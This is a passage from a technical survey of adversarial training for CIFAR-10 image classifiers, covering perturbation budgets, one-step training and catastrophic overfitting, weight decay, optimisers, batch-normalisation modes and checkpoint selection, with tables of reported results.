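The perturbation budget ε can differ between training and testing. Gowal and colleagues raised ε by 10% and 20% in training, to 8.8/255 and 9.6/255, and still tested at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.65% and 51.81%. This gain of up to a point was about twice what they got by going from 10 attack steps to 16, and it required no extra passes through the network. Clean accuracy fell from an average of 84.85% to 82.13% and 83.60%, though it varied by ±1.20 points between baseline runs.

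With the extra training images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. TRADES gained 0.89 points at 8.8/255 without the extra images and lost 0.24 with them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES benefits less reliably because its penalty already controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. A larger perturbation budget in training seems worth trying for plain PGD-AT, but anyone comparing two methods should check that both used the same budget, because changing it can shift the result by about a point, which is as much as many new methods are reported to add.

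Training with too large a perturbation budget lowers robust accuracy. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested budgets from 0.03 to 0.15 when training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. As the budget increased, robust accuracy against attacks of size 8/255 rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the budget passed about 0.06 (15/255).

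### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Training with a one-step attack, the minimum, takes only twice as much compute as standard training. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had no robustness to PGD, and for some years researchers thought one-step training was not worth pursuing. Wong and colleagues showed that it can work if the attack starts from uniform noise. They trained PreActResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

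| Start of the one-step attack | α | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Robust accuracy improved as the step size α grew to 10/255, but was zero for step sizes above 11/255. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the need for training images to cover the whole range of allowed changes. An 8-level step from the clean image changes nearly every colour value by exactly 8 levels, so the network isn't trained on smaller changes. A 16-level step from uniform noise has the same result because it carries every value past the limit, and clipping brings the change back to exactly 8. A 10-level step from the same noise puts 62.5% of values at the limit and leaves the rest spread out within it.

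When Wong and colleagues trained their network for 40 epochs with a seven-step PGD attack and modern speed-ups, it reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes. One-step training with the same speed-ups took 12 minutes and scored 4.6 points lower. They describe one-step training as being as effective as PGD training, and it does match the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure came from a different network and a much slower training schedule. Wong and colleagues also confirmed that the robustness from one-step training was real by using an exact verification method on small MNIST networks. They proved 96.8% of test images safe at a budget of 0.1 after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

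Wong and colleagues named the failure behind the zeros catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, while accuracy under FGSM rises. Robust overfitting is a different problem, a gradual decline on test images that also affects multi-step training. The learning-rate schedule and number of epochs, like the start and step size, can make a collapse more likely. Wong and colleagues suggest running a five-step attack on one training batch at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping this way raised accuracy in the table's two failed settings, but only to 38.86% and 40.38%.

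Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by saving the weights every 100 batches, and in one run every 25. In a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Robust accuracy fell by about 70% along the path, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, so it would neither push the weights back nor reveal the collapse to someone monitoring it.

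Testing with a short attack doesn't reveal the collapse either. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% during the collapse, so the check at the end of each epoch needs more than three steps. Running ten steps on a single batch adds almost no compute to an epoch.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high for some sizes and very low for others, including steps much smaller than the one used in training. They conclude that the network had learned to resist changes of particular sizes, which fits Wong and colleagues' account of the missing interior.

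### How close the fast methods now come

Several groups have since tried to close the gap to multi-step training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks. The PGD-AT figure is Pang and colleagues' baseline, and the last row is Pan's result. The other figures come from *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 110-epoch schedule as Pang and colleagues.

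| Method | Attack steps in training | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 10 | 48.51% |
| MART | 10 | 47.74% |
| LAS-AWP | 10 | 49.46% |
| FGSM with uniform start | 1 | 42.80% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 44.54% |
| GAT | 1 | 47.68% |
| Pan's method | 1 | 50.45% |

Wong and colleagues' method, in the fourth row, is 5.7 points behind PGD-AT. N-FGSM, which uses stronger starting noise and doesn't clip the perturbation to the budget, is 4 points behind. GAT, which adds a penalty to the loss, is within a point of PGD-AT, and Pan's method is nearly two points ahead.

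Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images drops by more than a set amount. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none collapsed with them. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, which is 0.25 points above a multi-step reference, with roughly half the computation. The saving is smaller than the step count suggests because each update needs three forward passes. The result shows that a carefully built one-step method can beat the standard recipe on the standard benchmark. It does not show that one step is as good as ten when everything else is equal, because Pan's training loss also includes softened labels and two penalties that plain PGD-AT lacks.

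Zhao and colleagues say their one-step method takes about a tenth of the computation of MART and LAS-AWP. Based on the number of passes alone, the ratio would be 2 to 11, or nearly a fifth. Their method scored 59.33% under PGD-50, compared with 55.20% for LAS-AWP. However, PGD scores are a poor guide to AutoAttack scores across such different methods. LAS-AWP, for example, scores almost six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-50.

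Reliability on other datasets is a bigger concern than the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Teymourian and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 networks on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, without retuning each method for it. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM scored 1.90%, another recent method called AAER scored 1.89%, and their own method, SORA, scored 35.54%. They searched for settings that would make the older methods work well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10, but found none.

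SORA adjusts the step size during training. It compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, which the weight update produces with almost no extra computation. A long step is safe when the two agree, because the loss is then close to linear in the pixels. If they disagree, SORA shortens the step for the next batch. It also draws a separate step for each colour value, between zero and the current maximum. On CIFAR-10 that maximum stayed at 16/255 for nearly all of training, the same size that caused a collapse when Wong and colleagues used it as a fixed step. On PathMNIST the maximum kept changing, and the adjustment mattered much more than the random draws. Removing the adjustment lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the draws lowered it by only 0.2 points.

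Ten steps remain the safer choice for a dependable baseline. One-step training makes sense for trying many settings quickly, provided that every run is tested against a multi-step attack.

### Stopping the attack early for some images

Another way to save passes is to give different images different numbers of steps. Zhang and colleagues stop the attack on an image τ steps after the network misclassifies it, where τ is a small number such as 0, 1, 2 or 3. Images that the network still classifies correctly get all K steps. Setting τ = K gives the ordinary attack.

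Their main argument concerns clean accuracy. A full ten-step attack can carry an image far across the decision boundary, into a region that the network associates with another category. Training then asks the network to give different labels to images that look alike to its inner layers, and it loses accuracy on ordinary pictures as a result. An attack that stops just past the boundary still shows the network where it is wrong, without mixing the categories so badly. It also gets harder on its own as training goes on, because a more robust network takes more steps to fool. Most of the savings therefore come early in training. (A program realises them only if it drops the finished images from the batch.)

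With a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10, stopping the attack early gave 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 45.80% for the PGD-AT baseline. Because the attack no longer overshoots, the method also works with a larger perturbation budget during training. At 16/255, it gave 87.00% clean accuracy and 49.86% under PGD-20. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

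However, the baseline, Mądry and colleagues' figure from 2017, was weak. Pang and colleagues later got 86.07% clean accuracy and 56.60% accuracy under PGD-10 from plain PGD-AT on the similar WRN-34-10. Zhang and colleagues also tested only with FGSM, PGD and the optimisation-based C&W attack, which they ran with 30 PGD steps.

Pang and colleagues compared the idea with their own ResNet-18 baseline and added AutoAttack to the evaluation. They raised τ by one at each of two epochs, as shown in the column headings.

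| Test | Full attack | Epochs 40 and 70 | Epochs 40 and 100 | Epochs 60 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.52% | 86.52% | 86.56% | 85.67% |
| PGD-10 | 53.58% | 52.65% | 53.22% | 52.90% |
| AutoAttack | 48.51% | 46.6% | 46.04% | 45.96% |

Stopping the attack early raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowers robust accuracy by less than one point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues saw a similar result when they used four steps for every image instead of ten, which raised clean accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.9. Stopping early therefore seems to trade robustness for clean accuracy in the same way as a weaker attack.

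Pang and colleagues did not combine early stopping with a larger training budget, the setting where Zhang and colleagues had their best PGD results, so the case for that combination remains open. Newer work also gives some support for using weaker attacks on images that the network already gets wrong. In one-step training, Zhao and colleagues sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the correct label and halved the budget for the lowest of 32 groups. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41. Given the AutoAttack results for early stopping, gains this small also need testing with AutoAttack before anyone relies on them.

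## Setting the optimiser, weight decay and normalisation

Once the attack has altered a batch of images, the rest of the training step is ordinary network training. One of its settings, weight decay, can change robust accuracy by more than many new defences do, yet researchers comparing defences have often given these settings little attention.

### The usual settings

| Setting | Usual value on CIFAR-10 |
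|---|---|
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum 0.9 |
| Batch size | 128 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by ten twice |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Augmentation | random crops and horizontal flips |

The program pads each image by 4 pixels on every side and crops a random 32 by 32 square. The attack then perturbs the cropped and flipped image. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Pang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and cut it after epochs 100 and 105.

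SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after every batch. The pseudocode for PGD-AT ended with a plain gradient step, and momentum and weight decay replace that line with three:

```
g ← gradient of loss with respect to θ, plus λ · θ
v ← 0.9 · v + g
θ ← θ − η · v
```

The vector v accumulates past gradients, which smooths out differences between batches. If g stayed the same, v would grow to ten times the size of g. The weight decay is λ, and λθ is the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖².

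The penalty pulls the weights towards zero at a rate that depends on the product of λ and the learning rate η. With the usual values and no other force on the weights, each update would shrink them by about 0.05%, or about 18% over an epoch of 391 batches. With λ = 10⁻⁴, they would shrink by about 4% per epoch.

Recent papers still start from these values, with variations. Crawford and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 2026 with the usual momentum, learning rate and weight decay, but cut the learning rate every 50 epochs and added small rotations and colour changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) departs further, using a weight decay of 3.5 × 10⁻³ for a ResNet-18, seven times the usual value, and cutting the learning rate three times in 115 epochs.

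### What 21 earlier papers used

Pang and colleagues collected the CIFAR-10 settings of 21 adversarial training methods from the papers and their released code. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Nine of the methods used a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴, eight used 5 × 10⁻⁴ and four used 10⁻⁴. Only Rice and colleagues combined an initial learning rate of 0.1, cut twice during training, with a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

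The weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ probably spread from Mądry and colleagues' original code, since 5 × 10⁻⁴ is common elsewhere in deep learning. Many later papers therefore compared methods that differed in weight decay as well as in the idea under test. To measure how much this matters, Pang and colleagues started from Rice and colleagues' settings, changed them one at a time, and reported the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy from each run.

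### Weight decay

Lowering weight decay had a large effect on robust accuracy and almost none on clean accuracy.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
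| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On the WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy by 5.8 points, while clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. Tuning weight decay on clean accuracy would therefore have given no reason to prefer either value. Pang and colleagues also found that weight decay barely affected clean accuracy when they trained the network on clean images only.

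Gowal and colleagues ran a similar sweep on a WRN-28-10 at about the same time, and got a much flatter curve.

| Weight decay | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69% | 45.74% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 84.95% | 49.34% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.04% | 50.72% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 84.85% | 50.80% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 85.16% | 50.44% |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 79.47% | 47.61% |

Pang et al. and Gowal et al. both got their best result with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Using 10⁻⁴ instead lowered the result by 5.8 points in Pang et al.'s study but by only 0.1 in Gowal et al.'s. When Gowal et al. added 500,000 training images, the gap grew to 1.0 point.

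The cause of the disagreement is unclear. Both groups trained for 100 epochs at the full learning rate before the first cut, and both selected a checkpoint by its robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used a slightly shallower network, different software and Nesterov momentum, though Nesterov momentum made little difference when Pang and colleagues tried it. Some code bases also include a factor of one half in the penalty and others do not, so a setting of 10⁻⁴ in one could be equivalent to 2 × 10⁻⁴ in another. But Pang and colleagues lost 3.5 points even at 2 × 10⁻⁴, so this would not be enough to explain the disagreement. The value 5 × 10⁻⁴ is therefore a well-supported default, but how much worse other values perform seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

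Very high weight decay also does harm. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) gives the usual explanation that too little decay lets the network overfit, while too much keeps the weights so small that the network fits the training data poorly. In Gowal and colleagues' sweep, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻³ lowered robust accuracy by 3.2 points and clean accuracy by 5.4 points.

### Why weight decay might matter

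Many convolutions in these networks feed straight into a batch normalisation layer, which divides out any overall change in the size of their weights. An overall reduction in the weights of those convolutions therefore doesn't in itself make the network less sensitive to its input.

Pang and colleagues suggest overfitting as an explanation. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but its robust test accuracy also started to fall earlier. To test whether this explained the gap in robustness, they trained again with weight decays of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ and cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the fall began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one with 5 × 10⁻⁴ but were still less robust.

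That suggests earlier overfitting is only part of the reason. But cutting the learning rate early also shortened the time at the full rate from 100 epochs to 40, and shorter training can lower robust accuracy without any change in weight decay. With the usual weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, Gowal and colleagues got 47.25% from a 50-epoch run, 49.89% from 100 epochs and 50.80% from 200. A fairer test would have included a run with the same early cuts and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴.

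Pang and colleagues also suggest that a suitable weight decay moves the decision boundary further from the images. They plotted the network's predictions around sample images, with one axis along the change found by PGD-10 and the other in a random direction. The region of correct predictions was wider with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. But a wide margin in the direction of the attack is nearly the same thing as high robust accuracy, so the plots show the improvement more than they explain it.

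A third possible explanation is flatness, meaning that small changes to a network's weights barely raise its loss on attacked images. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that methods which improve flatness, including weight decay, also improve robustness. This is consistent with the explanation, but flatness may accompany robustness without causing it.

### TRADES and the contradictory rankings

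The effect also holds for TRADES. In Pang and colleagues' tests on a WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255, raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 or 2.9 points, depending on the normalisation mode. On a WRN-34-20, the gains were 3.0 and 3.8 points. The paper's text gives the gain as about 4 points, which matches only the largest of these. The two lower-compute methods they tried, one-step training and free training, gained 1.1 and 1.4 points.

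This helps to explain a contradiction in the literature. The original TRADES paper ranked TRADES above PGD-AT, Rice and colleagues ranked PGD-AT above TRADES, and Gowal and colleagues put TRADES back on top. In slides for a conference talk, Pang and colleagues noted that the three papers had used different combinations of weight decay. Their own AutoAttack results for the WRN-34-10, all at 8/255 and with normalisation in train mode, give the same three rankings:

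| Combination used by | Decay in TRADES | Decay in PGD-AT | TRADES | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRADES paper | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.94% | 48.72% |
| Rice and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.94% | 52.19% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 53.83% | 52.19% |

With equal weight decay TRADES wins both times, by 2.2 and 1.6 points. PGD-AT wins only when it alone has the better setting.

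Raising the weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁴ added 2.4 points to TRADES within Pang and colleagues' own code, but the result was only 1.2 points above the network the TRADES group had released. At the original budget of 0.031, the released network scored 53.08%. Pang and colleagues' rerun with the original weight decay scored 51.85%, and their five runs with the higher weight decay averaged 54.28%.

### Batch size and learning rate

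A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates per epoch. The linear scaling rule compensates by multiplying the learning rate by the same factor by which the batch size increases. The following figures are Pang and colleagues' PGD-10 accuracies with the learning rate fixed at 0.1 and with it scaled.

| Batch size | ResNet-18, fixed | ResNet-18, scaled | WRN-34-10, fixed | WRN-34-10, scaled |
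|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 51.31% | 52.48% | 54.69% | 54.86% |
| 128 | 53.58% | 53.58% | 56.60% | 56.60% |
| 256 | 52.20% | 52.52% | 52.90% | 56.09% |
| 512 | 50.69% | 53.36% | 50.17% | 55.49% |

On the WRN-34-10, a batch size of 512 lowered the score by 6.4 points at the fixed learning rate and by 1.1 at the scaled rate. Much of the loss at the fixed rate may be the weight-decay effect again. Quadrupling the batch size leaves a quarter as many updates per epoch, so at a fixed learning rate the weights shrink only a quarter as much, as if weight decay were 1.25 × 10⁻⁴. The resulting score of 50.17% is close to the 49.45% that the same network got with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. A batch size of 256 corresponds to a weight decay of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and scored 52.90%, close to the 52.08% for 2 × 10⁻⁴. Scaling the learning rate restores the usual shrinkage.

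Gowal and colleagues also scaled the rate for larger batches, and their results varied little: 50.80% at 128, 50.74% at 256, 51.68% at 512 and 50.60% at 1,024. They found the shape of the schedule more important. Two sudden cuts gave 50.80%, a smooth cosine decay to zero 47.49%, and an exponential decay 47.73%. (The cuts also set off robust overfitting, so they affect the choice of checkpoint.)

Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, made almost no difference. When Pang and colleagues tried it over 10, 15 and 20 epochs, AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 points on both the ResNet-18 and the WRN-34-10.

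### SGD, Adam and newer optimisers

Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. AdamW is a version that applies weight decay separately from this rescaling. Both did much worse than SGD in Pang and colleagues' AutoAttack tests.

| Optimiser | ResNet-18 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 48.51% | 52.19% |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 48.22% | 51.93% |
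| Adam | 44.04% | 46.52% |
| AdamW | 42.39% | 45.79% |

On the ResNet-18, Adam actually had the higher clean accuracy, 83.20% compared with 82.52% for SGD, so clean accuracy was again a poor guide.

The comparison may be unfair to AdamW, though. Pang and colleagues gave both Adam variants an initial learning rate of 0.0001 and mention no change to weight decay. AdamW usually shrinks the weights at each update by the learning rate times the weight decay. If they kept weight decay at 5 × 10⁻⁴, it would shrink the weights by only about 0.2% in total over the first 100 epochs, which is almost no weight decay. AdamW's score on the WRN-34-10 is close to the 46.43% that SGD reached with too little weight decay. A fair test would tune weight decay separately for each optimiser.

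Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Muon, a newer optimiser, in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. Muon treats each layer's accumulated gradient as a matrix and replaces it with an approximately orthogonal one, so that no single direction dominates the update. On a WRN-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy was 46.71% with Muon, 44.11% with SGD and 42.47% with AdamW.

These figures are weak evidence for replacing SGD, because the SGD baseline is 8 points below Pang and colleagues' result for the same type of network, and Muon's score is still 5.5 points below that result. Yan and colleagues report an initial learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the usual value, with the usual weight decay. Under SGD, weight decay then initially shrinks the weights ten times as much per step. This is equivalent to a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻³ at the usual learning rate, which was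 clearly too much in Gowal and colleagues' sweep. Yan and colleagues also used a different inner attack and schedule, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the low baseline.

SGD also beat Muon on a PreActResNet-18 in the same study, with 45.81% accuracy against 43.86% under an adaptive version of PGD. It did better on ImageNet too, where Yan and colleagues trained against two kinds of perturbation at once, although they had done little tuning for Muon. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 remains the better-tested choice for CIFAR-10.

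### Label smoothing, activations and augmentation

Label smoothing trains the network towards a softened target, such as 90% probability for the correct label with the remainder spread over the others. Pang and colleagues found that a smoothing of 0.2 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 49.20% on the ResNet-18 and from 52.19% to 53.00% on the WRN-34-10. Because smoothing can cause gradient masking, they also used RayS, an attack that uses the network's final label but no gradients. The gains under RayS were smaller, at 0.3 and 0.2 points. Gowal and colleagues found no clear trend, with accuracy of 50.26% at a smoothing of 0.1 and 51.25% at 0.2, compared with a baseline of 50.80%.

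Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function has a similarly modest effect. Pang and colleagues found that Softplus, which rounds off the ReLU's corner, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.5 points on a WRN-34-10 and by 0.4 on a WRN-34-20. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES gained 1.4 points, and they suggest that smaller networks benefit more. Gowal and colleagues got 50.61% with Softplus, slightly below their ReLU baseline, and 51.40% with SiLU, another smooth function.

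Some activations looked much worse than ReLU. On the ResNet-18, for example, tanh reached 49.12% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 53.58% for ReLU. But Pang and colleagues had also lowered weight decay to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for tanh and three other activations, because the usual value gave far worse results with them. The comparisons between these four and ReLU therefore reflect the change in weight decay as well as the change in activation.

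Softplus and a smoothing of 0.1 each raised the WRN-34-10's score by about half a point, but together they raised it by only 0.8 points, to 53.01%. Both are optional, and a paper that uses them should also apply them to its baselines.

Stronger augmentation mostly failed to help. Gowal and colleagues tried three schemes that work well in ordinary training, and all scored below plain crops and flips. RandAugment was the worst, at 47.37%. Randomly turning a fifth of the images grey raised the score by 0.7 points to 51.49%, but adding strong colour changes as well lowered it to 49.51%.

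### Batch normalisation during the attack

In train mode, batch normalisation rescales each channel with the mean and variance of the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. It also updates running averages of the mean and variance, which it uses in eval mode, when there may be no batch to measure. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) points out that using these averages assumes training and test images have the same distribution, which is no longer true when the test images are adversarially changed.

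PGD-AT runs the network many times per batch, so the programmer has to choose a mode for the attack as well as for the weight update. With a ten-step attack in train mode, one training step goes as follows:

1. The first pass sees the images with random starting noise. The layers normalise them with the batch's own statistics and blend these into the running averages.
2. The next nine passes do the same for images that the attack has partly altered.
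3. The final pass, for the weight update, sees the finished adversarial images and blends in their statistics too.

The running averages therefore mix statistics from every stage of the attack. If each new pass gets a weight of one tenth, a common default, only about 15% of the long-run average comes from finished adversarial images, 5% from images with starting noise, and 80% from the stages in between. The latest batch accounts for 69% of the average because it enters eleven times.

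When the model is in eval mode during the attack, the ten attack passes use the stored running averages and leave them unchanged. The program then switches back to train mode for the weight update, so only finished adversarial images enter the averages. Eval mode also lets the attack treat each image separately, as at test time, whereas in train mode each image's result depends on the others in its batch.

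The two kinds of statistics differ because attacked images produce different activations from clean ones. In Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images, the layers for attacked images had larger running means and variances. Even in a network trained only on attacked images, the batch variance differed from the running variance in some channels at the end of training.

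Mądry et al. and Rice et al. ran the attack with the network in train mode, while the TRADES code runs it with the network in eval mode. Pang et al. tried both modes on six networks.

| Network | Clean, train | Clean, eval | AutoAttack, train | AutoAttack, eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 83.48% | 48.51% | 48.75% |
| SENet-18 | 82.20% | 84.11% | 48.72% | 48.95% |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.38% | 86.33% | 51.58% | 51.24% |
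| GoogleNet | 83.97% | 85.26% | 48.73% | 48.83% |
| DPN26 | 83.67% | 84.56% | 48.50% | 48.30% |
| WRN-34-10 | 86.07% | 87.38% | 52.19% | 51.93% |

Eval mode raised clean accuracy on all six networks, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. AutoAttack accuracy changed by at most 0.34 points, rising for three and falling for the other three.

Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode because it keeps the intermediate images out of the running averages. This is sensible, but it does not obviously explain the gain in clean accuracy, since the early passes in train mode use the images closest to clean ones. Another possible explanation is that eval mode slightly weakens the attack, since weaker training attacks tend to raise clean accuracy. The attack searches for changes that fool the network when it uses running averages, but the weight update uses batch statistics, under which those changes may do less harm. Comparing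 the loss on the same altered images in both modes would test this.

Xie and Yuille removed a different mismatch, between the network's behaviour in training and at test time, by also using the running averages in training for the last 10 of 110 epochs. ImageNet accuracy under their 2,000-step attack rose from 39.2% to 42.2% without extra computation. The gain may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still uses eval mode for the attack and train mode for the update. This takes one line of code to switch to eval mode before the attack and another to switch back after it. If the second line is missing, the running averages never update and the network trains with their starting values, so it is worth checking that they change after the first batch.

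## Choosing which checkpoint to keep

A training program usually saves the network's weights at regular intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. In ordinary training the last checkpoint is normally about as good as any other, but in adversarial training it can be much less robust than an earlier one. Keeping the last checkpoint can reduce robust accuracy by more than a poor choice of weight decay would.

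### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked its robust test error under PGD-10. The error reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the error on attacked training images kept falling, a pattern they named robust overfitting. Clean test error fell from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so anyone watching only clean accuracy would have kept the last checkpoint and lost 8.2 percentage points of robust accuracy.

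The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest error | Final error | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure overstates how much robust error would rise in a normal run. Rice and colleagues took a network that another group had trained and released, with a robust error of 66.4%, and continued training it at a low learning rate. Its robust error fell to 62.7% and then rose, with large swings between epochs. Under a Euclidean budget of 128/255, robust error rose less, by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on SVHN.

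The decline also appears under stronger attacks. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 had 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.19% at its last. With TRADES the drop was smaller, from 50.1% to 48.17%.

The decline on CIFAR-10 starts soon after a learning-rate cut, but Rice and colleagues still saw overfitting when they replaced the sudden cuts with a linear, cosine or cyclic schedule, or with many small cuts. None of these schedules reached as low an error as the one with sudden cuts. On SVHN, where they started at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the decline began before any cut, so a low learning rate seems to matter more than the cut itself.

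The best epoch also differs between set-ups. Gowal and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150, and their best epoch came shortly after the second cut. A stopping epoch copied from another paper may therefore be wrong by dozens of epochs.

### Early stopping with held-out images

The usual solution is early stopping, which in practice often means training to the end and going back to an earlier checkpoint:

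1. Before training, set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and never train on them.
2. After each epoch, attack these images with PGD-10, with the network in eval mode, and record the robust accuracy.
3. Save the weights whenever that accuracy is the highest so far.
4. At the end, load the saved weights and run the test attack on the test images once.

The check needs held-out images because robust overfitting, unlike catastrophic overfitting, doesn't show up on training images. Attacking 1,000 images with ten-step PGD adds only about 2% to an epoch's computation. Gowal and colleagues used a stronger check, PGD-40 on 1,024 images, which adds about 7%.

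At an error rate near 47%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This is small compared with an eight-point decline but too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably. That matters little, since neighbouring checkpoints tend to be about equally good. Using this procedure with a PreActResNet-18, Rice and colleagues selected a checkpoint with a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run.

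### Selection on the test set

Choosing the checkpoint by its test score would have gained only 0.2 points in that run, and Rice and colleagues concluded that the practice does not seem to overfit the test set significantly. It is still wrong, because the published figure becomes the best of up to 200 measurements on images meant for an independent evaluation. The gain is also larger for methods whose accuracy varies more from epoch to epoch, so it does not cancel out in a comparison.

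Several well-known figures come from test-set selection. According to Rice and colleagues, TRADES relied on it for its published robust error of 43.4%. When they trained TRADES to the end themselves, its error rose to 50.6%. Their own 43.2% for PGD-AT is also the lowest error on the test set, as are the other figures in the "lowest error" column above. (Whether PGD-AT with early stopping really equals TRADES is a separate dispute.)

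In newer papers, Pan chose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, as did Wu and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues define their best checkpoint as the epoch with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, but they don't say in their description of the set-up which images they used. Yan and colleagues used a small validation subset and warn that their protocol may bias the selection.

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set usually distorts a comparison less than comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last. On CIFAR-10, that mismatch alone can produce an eight-point gap between two identical training runs.

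### Other remedies for overfitting

Rice and colleagues also tested standard remedies for overfitting, tuning the strength of each on a PreActResNet-18. An ℓ1 penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an ℓ2 penalty is ordinary weight decay. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. For the last row, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them.

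| Remedy | Final robust error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
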